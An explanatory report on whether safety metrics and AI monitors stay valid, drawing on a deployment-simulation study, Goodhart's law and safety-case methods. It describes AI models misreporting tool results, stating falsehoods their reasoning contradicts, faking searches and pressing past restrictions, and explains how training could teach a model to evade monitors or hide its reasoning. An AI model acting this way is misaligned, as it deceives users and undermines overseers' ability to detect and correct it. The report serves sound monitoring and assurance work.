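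## Do forecasts made from a metric come true, and does the link last?

In prospective validation, a company writes down what its metric predicts, waits, and compares the prediction with what happened. Because the prediction comes first, nobody can adjust a threshold to fit the outcome, as an investigator could when replaying old records and already knowing which sites had accidents.

### Writing the forecast down

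Industry bodies disagree about whether leading indicators predict anything. INGAA, which represents American gas pipeline companies, writes that the best indicators are those whose scores have been proven to correlate with later results. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, writes that leading metrics help companies manage developments but do not predict the future. Some metrics may predict later results while others don't, so a company has to test its own.

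Suppose the agent company believes that 1 in 100 out-of-scope actions deletes a customer's data. It estimates from its alerts that about 20 out-of-scope actions happen each week, so in January it forecasts 10 deletions for the year. If the forecast is right, chance would still spread the total between 5 and 17 in about 19 years out of 20, so the company records this range too. It also decides in advance to count deletions from customer complaints, because customers will probably notice missing data and their complaints don't depend on the monitor.

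If customers report 25 deletions, the forecast was wrong. Either the monitor misses more violations than the company thought, or deletions make up a larger share of violations than it thought. If customers report 10, the forecast was right, but this may prove little, because a company that had 10 deletions the year before could have made the same forecast without a monitor. A useful metric has to forecast better than assuming no change, and it can only do so when the outcome changes.

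According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 "highly recommends", but does not require, using leading metrics to estimate the risk that remains after mitigation, comparing those estimates with lagging results, and continually recalibrating the leading metrics. Another clause covers using data other than SPIs to check and improve the SPIs' predictive power.

The company should measure the monitor's catch rate before it recalibrates, because recalibration can hide a fault. After 25 deletions, it could change its assumed share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40, and the formula would fit again. But if the real cause was a drop in the catch rate, the company would have a wrong share and a failing monitor.

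### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which tested the company's forecasts of how often its models would misbehave after release. The researchers took random ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders, which are language models with fixed instructions, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the resulting rates were the forecasts. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real replies.

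The main test covered GPT-5.4 and used about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results come from these later forecasts.

Here are six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies:

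| Behaviour | Real rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Complying with requests about violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting information as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
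| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios rather than differences. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the behaviours range from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

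The researchers' formal comparison also found no overall gain over assuming no change. They scored each forecast rate *p* by how improbable it made the real result:

score = −[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)]

Here *N* is the number of real replies and *K* is the number with the misbehaviour. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average because of two misses, shown in the last two rows of the table. Together, they worsened its total score by about 1.7 times its net improvement on the other 18 behaviours.

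The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

A developer can't use this result directly, because before release it knows which changes the simulation predicts but not which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight cases.

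Part of the error was constant, so recalibration can correct for it. The simulation estimated that GPT-5.2 would produce harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 56.0. It then forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 63.4. Multiplying that forecast by the ratio of the real to the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 gives about 54, which is much closer. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content, the same adjustment would have improved the forecast for four, worsened it for three, and made little difference for two.

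The worst forecast, for use of the browser as a calculator, was off by a factor of 21. To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time on its own conversations. This removed any difference in what users asked, so any remaining error came from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including this one, arose mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real product. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the likely main cause, a difference in how the two systems generated replies, but they still need to test the fix with a new forecast.

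*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The 6 March forecasts, which preceded GPT-5.4's release, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The method is promising for spotting large changes in common misbehaviour, but a developer shouldn't yet rely on any single forecast.

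### What a correct forecast can't show

The same graders score both the simulated and the real behaviour, so a correct forecast shows that the simulation predicts the graders' count, but not that the count matches the real amount of misbehaviour. For example, if the agent company had simulated its model update with its usual monitor, it would have forecast three confirmed alerts a week and then counted three, even though violations tripled.

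The graders' errors matter most for the rarest behaviours, where a few false flags per 100,000 replies could make up most of the count. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for its published safety reports, and they acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect. Independent researchers could check the graders by planting known misbehaviour among both the simulated and the real replies and comparing how much of it the graders catch in each.

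The study also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. An automated audit of the simulated replies would have found the browser trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, but this assumes that the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

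A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of ordinary test cases. The simulation therefore probably didn't make the model more likely to classify a conversation as a test than real use does, which strengthens the forecasts.

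The agent company would have a harder time with this method, because letting an unreleased agent act on customers' live files could cause the harm the company wants to forecast. OpenAI tried a substitute on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, using another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and other aids, the simulated sessions were so realistic that a model trying to pick the real one did little better than guessing.

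Even so, a simulation can't forecast events that are too rare to appear in it. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A test that size is just large enough to check the agent company's assumption about out-of-scope actions (1 in 100,000 tasks), but too small to check its assumption about deletions (1 in 10 million).

### Updates and new surroundings

A link that has passed such tests can still stop holding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with a model designed to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Each of its steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to something its users would not have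 approved.

The old evaluations may have worked well for the old models, but they stopped being a good guide because the new model could fail in a new way. OpenAI paused access, built evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. Because the replay used known cases, it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch the next new kind of failure.

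According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to consider whether a software update needs new SPIs and to record which version of the system produced each piece of SPI data. The version records make it possible to drop old data when it no longer applies.

The system can also stay the same while its surroundings change. On his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman describes perception software trained on data from cool weather in the north-eastern United States, when nobody wears shorts outdoors. The software learns that something tan with green on top is a tree or a bush, but in summer it may be a person in shorts and a green shirt. An error rate measured in winter would be wrong by July.

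To catch such changes, Koopman recommends counting surprises, which are events that reveal something the developers didn't know about the world. If testers encounter one every hour, surprises will probably occur about as often after release. A rise could mean that the system has become worse or that the world has changed, and either is a reason to check the old error rates. The count works only if someone investigates odd events that did no harm.

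The way people use a model can change even without a new version. Williams and colleagues found that weekly misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. They warn that OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions in that time, which may explain some of the variation.

### Safeguards that loosen a little at a time

Denney and Pai describe practical drift, a slower way for a safety case to become invalid. Operators relax a safeguard to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. Each change may be reasonable on its own, and the lack of accidents makes the system look as safe as before, but its safety margin shrinks.

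A calculation shows why accidents can remain rare. Suppose a site has 1,000 dangerous situations a year and three independent safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. An accident happens only if all three fail. Each year the operator relaxes one more safeguard, raising its failure rate to 1 in 20.

| Year | Relaxed safeguards | Accidents expected per year | Chance of an accident that year |
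|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 12% |

By the fourth year the risk is 125 times the original, but there is an 86% chance that the site has had no accident in any of the four years. In that case, an operator who tracked only accidents would have had no reason to stop.

Denney and Pai propose tracking the risk ratio, the current estimated probability of an accident divided by the probability in the approved safety case. In their taxiing example, the first relaxed safeguard raised the ratio to about 1.5 but left the aircraft's risk category unchanged, because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. A ratio that rose over several periods would indicate drift before any aircraft left the runway.

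They also insist that the operator keep the old definition of a failure when it relaxes a rule. Suppose the agent company decides that the agent may share files with a customer's outside partners without asking. Those actions no longer count as out of scope, so confirmed alerts fall from three a week to two, although the agent behaves as before. To see the drift, the company has to count alerts under the old rule as well, at least until it has revised the safety case.

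### When the metric becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

| Form | Why the link breaks | Example in the agent service |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best score is partly luck | The company tries ten versions of the agent for a week each and releases the one with the fewest alerts |
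| Extremal | The link held only in the usual range | Training removes almost every violation the monitor recognises, and those left are mostly of kinds it misses |
| Causal | Someone changes the metric without changing what it is supposed to track | Cancelled tasks rise when violations do, so the company removes the cancel button |
| Adversarial | Someone gains from a good number | Reviewers with a bonus for low alert counts reject doubtful flags |

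The first error is easy to overlook because nobody has done anything wrong. If all ten versions are equally safe and average three confirmed alerts a week, the one with the fewest alerts will show zero or one in 89% of such trials, but its expected count for the next week is still three. The company can avoid the error by ignoring the trial count and measuring the chosen version again.

In AI development, training can weaken the link between a metric and the behavior it tracks. Reinforcement learning changes a model in whatever way raises its scores on tasks. If the score penalizes behavior that a monitor flags, alerts may fall because the model has learned to stop misbehaving, or because it has learned to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't catch.

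This is a particular worry for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In the deployment simulation, the graders for dishonest behaviour read this reasoning. For one category, they counted a false statement only if the reasoning indicated that the model knew it was false. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning would get a lower count while making just as many false statements.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. If the count of misbehaviour detected from reasoning falls after a switch to Astra, the model may be misbehaving less, or its reasoning may reveal less of its misbehaviour. To compare Astra with the model it replaced, OpenAI would have to measure the share of misbehaviour detected in each.

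OpenAI also said that automated graders do not see this reasoning during reinforcement learning. This is meant to keep what the model writes linked to what it is doing. If a grader lowered the score for a written plan to cheat, the model could raise its score by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. When the grader sees only the result, the model gains nothing directly from hiding the plan, so a separate monitor has a better chance of finding it.

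The rule doesn't remove all the pressure. Graders still score the answers, and habits the model learns in writing them could carry over into its reasoning. Reasoning may also become harder to read for other reasons, for example if a more capable model needs to write out fewer steps.

Williams and colleagues give some evidence on how much the reasoning matters. They replayed 100,000 conversations from a public collection with each of three models, with and without letting the graders see the reasoning. For dishonest and similar behaviour, the average forecast error was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The monitors that METR tested on agents depended much more on the reasoning, so the agent company should measure how much its own monitor depends on it.

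### When to test the link again

The company has to retest whenever something may have changed one of the hidden numbers in the chain from violation to alert: the share of violations that leave a trace, the share the monitor catches, or the share reviewers confirm. It also has to retest if the definition of a violation has changed.

| Event | What may have changed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Kinds of violation, and the share the monitor catches | Collect violations from the new version in a test copy and plant similar ones |
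| New tool | Share of violations that leave a log | Match logs with the records of another system |
| New monitor, or new instructions for it | Catch rate and false flags | Plant violations and harmless records |
| New customers or a new season | Mix of tasks | Measure the catch rate again on logs from the new mix |
| Relaxed safeguard or rule | What counts as a violation | Count under the old rule and the new one |
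| Bonus or training tied to the metric | Catch rate, and reviewers' decisions | Compare with customer complaints or an outside audit |

Until the test is finished, a metric that shows no problem is no evidence that the new version is safe. The company can limit the danger by giving the new version only a tenth of the tasks at first, so that it can restore the old version quickly and expose fewer customers if the link has failed. From its experience with a long-running model, OpenAI similarly recommends limited, monitored use before wider access, with the ability to pause or go back.

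Some changes happen without anyone noticing, so the company also needs regular tests. By the arithmetic used for proof tests of safety equipment, a metric that has one hidden break every two years and is tested every three months is unreliable about 6% of the time. To reduce this to 2%, the company has to test every four weeks. These figures assume that each test finds every break, but tests that use planted violations will miss some breaks if real violations have changed.

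A failed forecast should also trigger a test, but one miss in twenty is normal if the company forecasts 95% ranges. Four or more misses in 20 independent forecasts would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Ratiu and colleagues propose a related monitor, which checks whether violations of higher-level claims still come as a surprise after the company has updated its lower-level indicators. If they do, recalibrating again is unlikely to help, and the company should look for a different metric.

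## What should the argument for one indicator contain?

The agent company now has several kinds of evidence about its alert count, including planted violations, matched records and tests of its forecasts. Each covers one or two steps between a violating event and an alarm. To treat a week with few alerts as evidence that the assumption holds, the company needs a sub-argument, the part of the safety case where the company explains, with separate evidence, why the count would rise if the assumption failed.

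### Separate arguments for safety and for confidence

The idea of a sub-argument for each indicator grew out of a wider proposal about safety cases. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues suggested accompanying every safety argument with a confidence argument. The safety argument gives reasons to believe a system is safe, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the safety argument. Engineers had traditionally mixed the two, which made both harder to follow and led to unnecessary evidence.

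In the method summarised in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015), engineers mark the points in the safety argument where doubt could enter, such as a piece of evidence or a step from one claim to another. They then argue that each is both appropriate and trustworthy. BP's injury rate shows why both matter, because it would have been inappropriate evidence about explosions even if every injury had been recorded correctly. The agent company's alert count concerned the right events, but the model update made it untrustworthy.

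*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* applies the same idea to a system in use. It attaches a separate argument about operation to marked points in the argument engineers wrote during design.

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) derive indicators from doubts about the safety case. For each claim, they ask what could happen in operation to undermine it, and specify what to monitor and what result should trigger a review. If the claim is that a vehicle detects objects well enough, the operator counts missed pedestrians across the fleet, and a rate per 1,000 miles that exceeds the rate in testing by 10% triggers a review.

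They write that the safety case must also justify the effectiveness of the monitors and triggers, but leave the structure of that justification to later work. In their own example, it would have to show that the fleet will run long enough to distinguish a 10% rise from chance. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the fleet would need to run until it expected about 640 missed pedestrians at the old rate. The justification would also have to show that the operator can find out about pedestrians its vehicles missed.

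### Arguing for all the indicators together

Ratiu and colleagues instead write one argument for an operator's whole set of SPIs. Their top claim is that the operator uses the SPIs to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. The three supporting claims are that the operator has defined enough suitable SPIs, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds adequately.

They then raise eleven challenges to their own argument, four about definition, four about collection and analysis, and three about response. For example, the world may be too varied for any set of SPIs to be sufficient, or the response may come too late. Their eight meta-SPIs are meant to detect signs that these challenges apply.

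| Part of the argument | The meta-SPI goes off when |
|---|---|
| Definition | A loss occurs, but no lower-level SPI has been violated |
| Definition | A higher-level SPI is violated, but none below it |
| Collection and analysis | The same SPI is violated again before the earlier analysis is finished |
| Collection and analysis | Engineers find no conclusive cause for a violation |
| Collection and analysis | Violations continue, and neither their pattern nor other data explains why |
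| Response | A response doesn't prevent further violations of the same SPI |
| Response | Violations of higher-level claims are still a surprise after an update to the lower-level SPIs |
| Response | Violations continue after the operator has restricted the system |

The most telling of these is a loss with no earlier alarm, because it tests all the indicators at once and the operator doesn't have to know which one should have moved.

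It needs one correction before the agent company can use it. The safety case permits about ten unauthorised deletions a year, and these will usually happen without any indicator raising an alarm, because the assumption still holds. A monitor that went off at each one would give about ten false alarms a year. The company should instead count the deletions that no alarm preceded and compare the total with the permitted number. More than 17 in a year would be unlikely to happen by chance, so the company could conclude that its indicators had missed a failure.

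This monitor would not have raised an alarm at Davis-Besse, because staff found the cavity before it caused a loss. An operator should therefore treat the discovery of a serious hidden fault like a loss.

Ratiu and colleagues challenge only the claims they consider most uncertain. They don't challenge the claim that the operator collects SPI violations dependably, because they think dependable collection is easier to achieve. Yet they mention possible gaps in the collected data in one of their challenges.

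Experience in other fields suggests that the argument should also question whether the data will be collected. OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack, and nobody had connected the automatic check that Zhang and colleagues studied to the scores it needed. Some American airports submitted no results from projected threats. Dependable collection may be easier in cars, where one manufacturer controls the sensors, the recorder and the data link. But a recorder that starts only when two sensors agree will still miss cases where two of them fail.

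The omission matters because seven of the eight meta-SPIs require a recorded SPI violation. If the collection system stops working, the operator records no violations, and those seven cannot trigger. Only the monitor for losses can then reveal the problem, after someone has been harmed.

The safety case needs a separate argument for the link between each indicator and its assumption, because the evidence for a framework-wide argument can be good overall even when one indicator has no working link. A framework-wide argument is still useful for matters that all indicators share, such as who analyses an alarm and who can restrict the system.

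### What does consistency prove?

Denney and Pai connect indicators to the rest of the safety case more formally. Their "safety measurement basis" consists of the indicators, the data behind them and their links to the safety case. An indicator can link to a claim or assumption, to an event such as an aircraft leaving the centreline, or to a barrier such as emergency braking.

The safety argument for runway excursions works backwards from the accident. The risk is acceptable if the events that lead to an excursion are under control, and those events are under control if the barriers work and the initial causes are as rare as the engineers assumed. Indicators track how often the barriers work and how often the causes occur.

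They then define when the measurements and the argument are consistent. One operation, *F*, extracts the indicators from an argument. Another, *G*, takes a set of indicators and builds a bare argument around them. With *I* standing for "no change", they require

*F*; *G* ≤ *I* and *G*; *F* = *I*

where the semicolon means "followed by". The first condition means that extracting the indicators and rebuilding gives an argument that the original contains, although the original may include more reasoning. The second means that building an argument from the indicators and extracting them again returns exactly the same indicators.

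These conditions would show if the agent company's safety case stated a limit on deletions that no indicator measured, or if a weekly count belonged to no claim. NASA's 600 monthly metrics would have been a good candidate for this check.

But an indicator can meet both conditions and still not respond to a failure. In the taxiing example, Denney and Pai count a backup's successes by subtracting its recorded failures from the number of operations. Four failures in operation lowered the backup's estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. If the recorder had missed all four, the estimate would have risen to 81%, and the links in the safety case would have been the same.

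Consistency doesn't show that a threshold is sensible either. Denney and Pai set the backup's limit at two failures in ten operations. A backup that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of ten-operation periods.

### A sub-argument for the agent's alert count

The agent company's sub-argument should begin with a claim that someone could prove wrong, such as "If violating events rise from 20 to 60 a week, there is at least an 80% chance that we will raise an alarm within 21 days." "We monitor for out-of-scope actions" is too vague. Six narrower claims support the claim about the alarm.

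| Claim | Evidence | Strongest objection | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of violating events leave a trace | The company finds a log entry for each of 40 violations that customers complained about | Customers may not notice the violations that leave no trace | A tool that the agent can use without writing a log |
| The traces reach the logs from which the monitor takes its sample | Task counts from billing, the log store and the monitor agree | Tasks that crash may take their logs with them | A gap between the counts that nobody can explain |
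| The monitor and reviewers catch at least 54% of violations in the logs the monitor reads | They catch 180 of 300 planted violations | Planted violations may be easier to recognise than real ones | The monitor and reviewers catch at most one of the next 40 violations that customers report |
| The count has enough statistical power | A count of seven or more has a 79% chance in a week if violations triple, and 3.4% if the assumption holds | Violations may come in clusters | Weekly counts that vary much more than the calculation assumes |
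| The alarm comes in time | In timed drills, reviewers confirm a violation within five days | Reviewers may slow down when an update produces more flags | A drill that takes longer than five days |
| The company has retested the link since the last update | The version tags on the logs match the versions in the test records | The model's supplier may change it without notice | A log from a version that the company hasn't tested |

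The 80% in the main claim comes from taking the weaker end of the evidence at each step. The alarm on day 14 or day 21 depends on two full weeks of counts after the update.

| What the evidence supports | Alerts expected in a week if violations triple | Chance of an alarm within 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every violation is recorded and 60% are caught | 9.0 | 96% |
| Every violation is recorded and 54% are caught | 8.1 | 91% |
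| 90% are recorded and 54% are caught | 7.3 | 83% |

Writing down the evidence for each step shows that the metric could miss about one failure in six and still fit the data. Without doing this, the company could easily have published the 96%, because each of its best estimates supports it.

The company found logs for all 40 violations, which gives 95% confidence that at least 93% of such violations leave a log. It rounds this down to the 90% in the first claim. But this evidence covers only violations that customers noticed, so the company needs live drills to cover the others.

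The claim about timing depends on the harm. An alarm by day 21 is soon enough for unauthorized file reads by the agent but far too late for deletions. The sub-argument should therefore state that the alert count does not protect against deletions, and name the control that blocks them.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguish two ways to defeat a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. An audit that finds 60 violations in a week rebuts the claim that the agent stays within its limit. Discovering that the monitor was switched off undercuts the claim, because the alert count is no longer evidence for it, though the agent may still be within its limit. Refuting any of the six claims undercuts the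 company's assumption in the same way. The company then has to find other evidence for the assumption or restrict the agent until it has repaired the link.

All six claims must be true for the main claim to hold, so small doubts add up. If the company is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, it can be only 74% sure that all six are true. If it doesn't know how the doubts are related, it can guarantee no more than 70% confidence in all six. To guarantee 95%, it would have to be more than 99% sure of each claim.

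Independent lines of evidence for the same claim increase confidence in it. Under the simplest version of Guiochet and colleagues' formula, if planted violations justify 80% confidence in the catch rate and customer complaints justify 50%, together they justify 90%. The 90% figure doesn't hold if both kinds of evidence miss the same kinds of violations.

Such numbers are good for finding the weakest claim but shouldn't be taken too literally. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that outsiders struggle to trust an argument whose probabilities are subjective and can't be reproduced. The paper proposes having language models estimate the probabilities instead of the usual panel of experts. That could make the estimates easier to reproduce, but models can repeat the same mistake. An outsider can learn more by planting another 300 violations and counting how many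 the company catches.

### Who checks the monitor that checks the monitor?

One objection is that the sub-argument never ends. Planted violations test the monitor, but someone could ask for evidence that the planting works, and then for evidence that the check on the planting works. Ratiu and colleagues likewise add a layer with their meta-SPIs, a set they call incomplete.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose pursuing each doubt until it is no longer significant. This can happen quickly. Suppose the monitor is silently broken in 10% of weeks and planted violations reveal nine in ten of those breaks. That leaves undetected breaks in 1% of weeks. If another check finds nine in ten of those, the figure falls to 0.1%, and the company can reasonably stop pursuing that doubt.

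But the doubts shrink only if the checks fail for different reasons. If the log store loses everything from one tool, planting more violations in the store will not reveal the loss. The chain of checks should therefore end with something outside the company's monitoring, such as a customer's own list of deleted files. A company eager to release a product may also dismiss a doubt too early, so someone other than the product team should decide whether the doubt is significant.

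### Is it worth the cost?

Guiochet and colleagues warn that analysing doubts one by one can lead to complex confidence cases. A company with 20 indicators and six claims for each would have to support 120 claims and repeat many of the tests after every update.

If the 20 indicators use the same log store, reviewers and update process, the company can argue once for recording, timing and retesting. Each indicator then needs separate evidence only for its trace, catch rate and statistical power, which leaves 63 claims, 3 shared and 60 separate.

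The company should also put more effort into the indicators that its safety case relies on most. It can identify these by asking what would happen to the safety case without each one. If customers have to approve every deletion, the case for deletions rests mainly on that approval, and a short note on the deletion count may be enough. If the alert count is the only evidence that the agent stays within its scope after release, the company needs to support all six claims. If it lacks the resources to do so, it should rely less on the count, for example by giving the agent fewer permissions.

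### Can paperwork create false confidence?

A neat document can make a weak metric look better than it is. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) criticizes current practice for confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact, and safety cases written only as paperwork. He proposes that people developing a safety case look for ways the system may be unsafe.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the same danger as "paper safety". They report the AI safety researcher Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a safety case done properly is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's objection is strongest when teams collect evidence last, because a team that has already decided to release a model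 will tend to look for evidence that supports its decision.

The 1993 agreement about cracked reactor nozzles relied on staff seeing the deposits left by leaks in time. Davis-Besse kept relying on it for years after an engineer noted that staff could inspect only part of the reactor head. If the argument for the agreement had named a result that would refute it, such as a shutdown at which staff couldn't see every nozzle, the engineer's note should have been enough to reopen the question.

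The last column of the company's table is meant to do this, but it helps only if the company writes the conditions before it sees the results, gives each piece of evidence an expiry date, and lets someone outside the team try to meet the conditions.

No one has yet proved that such documents prevent accidents. Ratiu and colleagues plan to validate their meta-SPIs later, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy plan to observe their monitoring requirements in operation. Denney and Pai use invented numbers. The case for sub-arguments rests on past failures that asking one of the six questions would have exposed. That is reasonable support for a precaution that takes little effort, but weaker support for one that takes a lot.

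### How do AI developers justify their monitoring?

Several AI developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

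Some of the criteria concern indicators of how well a company's safeguards work, which are close relatives of SPIs.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 10% | None higher |
| A justification that meeting the thresholds keeps risk tolerable | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Six at 10% or below |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse meet their thresholds | 25% (six companies) | The other six lower |
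| Monitoring of whether safeguards remain effective | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Six at 10% or below |
| Repetition of safeguard tests by outsiders | 50% (Anthropic) | Ten at 10% or below |

A measurable threshold could be that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a safeguard succeed. Without one, a company has nothing to compare its monitoring results with, so it can't ask whether the metric would cross a threshold.

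Anthropic's framework came closest to a sub-argument. For models dangerous enough to need its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, the company had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk. That is better than choosing the evidence afterwards, but the company didn't have to show that the evidence would look different if the risk had become too high.

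The scores measure what companies promise in one type of document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down, and that they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Some relevant evidence appears elsewhere, such as OpenAI's test of its forecasts and the detection rates for Anthropic's training monitor. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the technology company G42. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

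Later work suggests that outsiders may have trouble even following what has changed. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' frameworks. It records that Anthropic removed a commitment to delete model weights, and that the company's announcement mentioned the removal of hard unilateral commitments in general but not this one. It also quotes a companion document's claim that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness". A reader can't tell from this what the tests were, how many failures they would have caught, or when they last took place.

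The AI safety cases that researchers have sketched don't fill the gap. Feakins and colleagues find that this literature concentrates on the decision to deploy and gives much less attention to the rest of a system's life. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a risk management profile from the American standards agency NIST both require monitoring after deployment. But a developer can run a monitor every day without knowing what share of failures it would catch.

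Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers let outside evaluators work inside the company and continuously examine its monitoring of internal agents. They also want developers to publish how they plan to respond to the findings. A written sub-argument could help an evaluator go straight to the claims that documents can't settle. To test them, the evaluator could plant violations that the company has never seen and compare the company's list of agent runs with the runs its monitor read.
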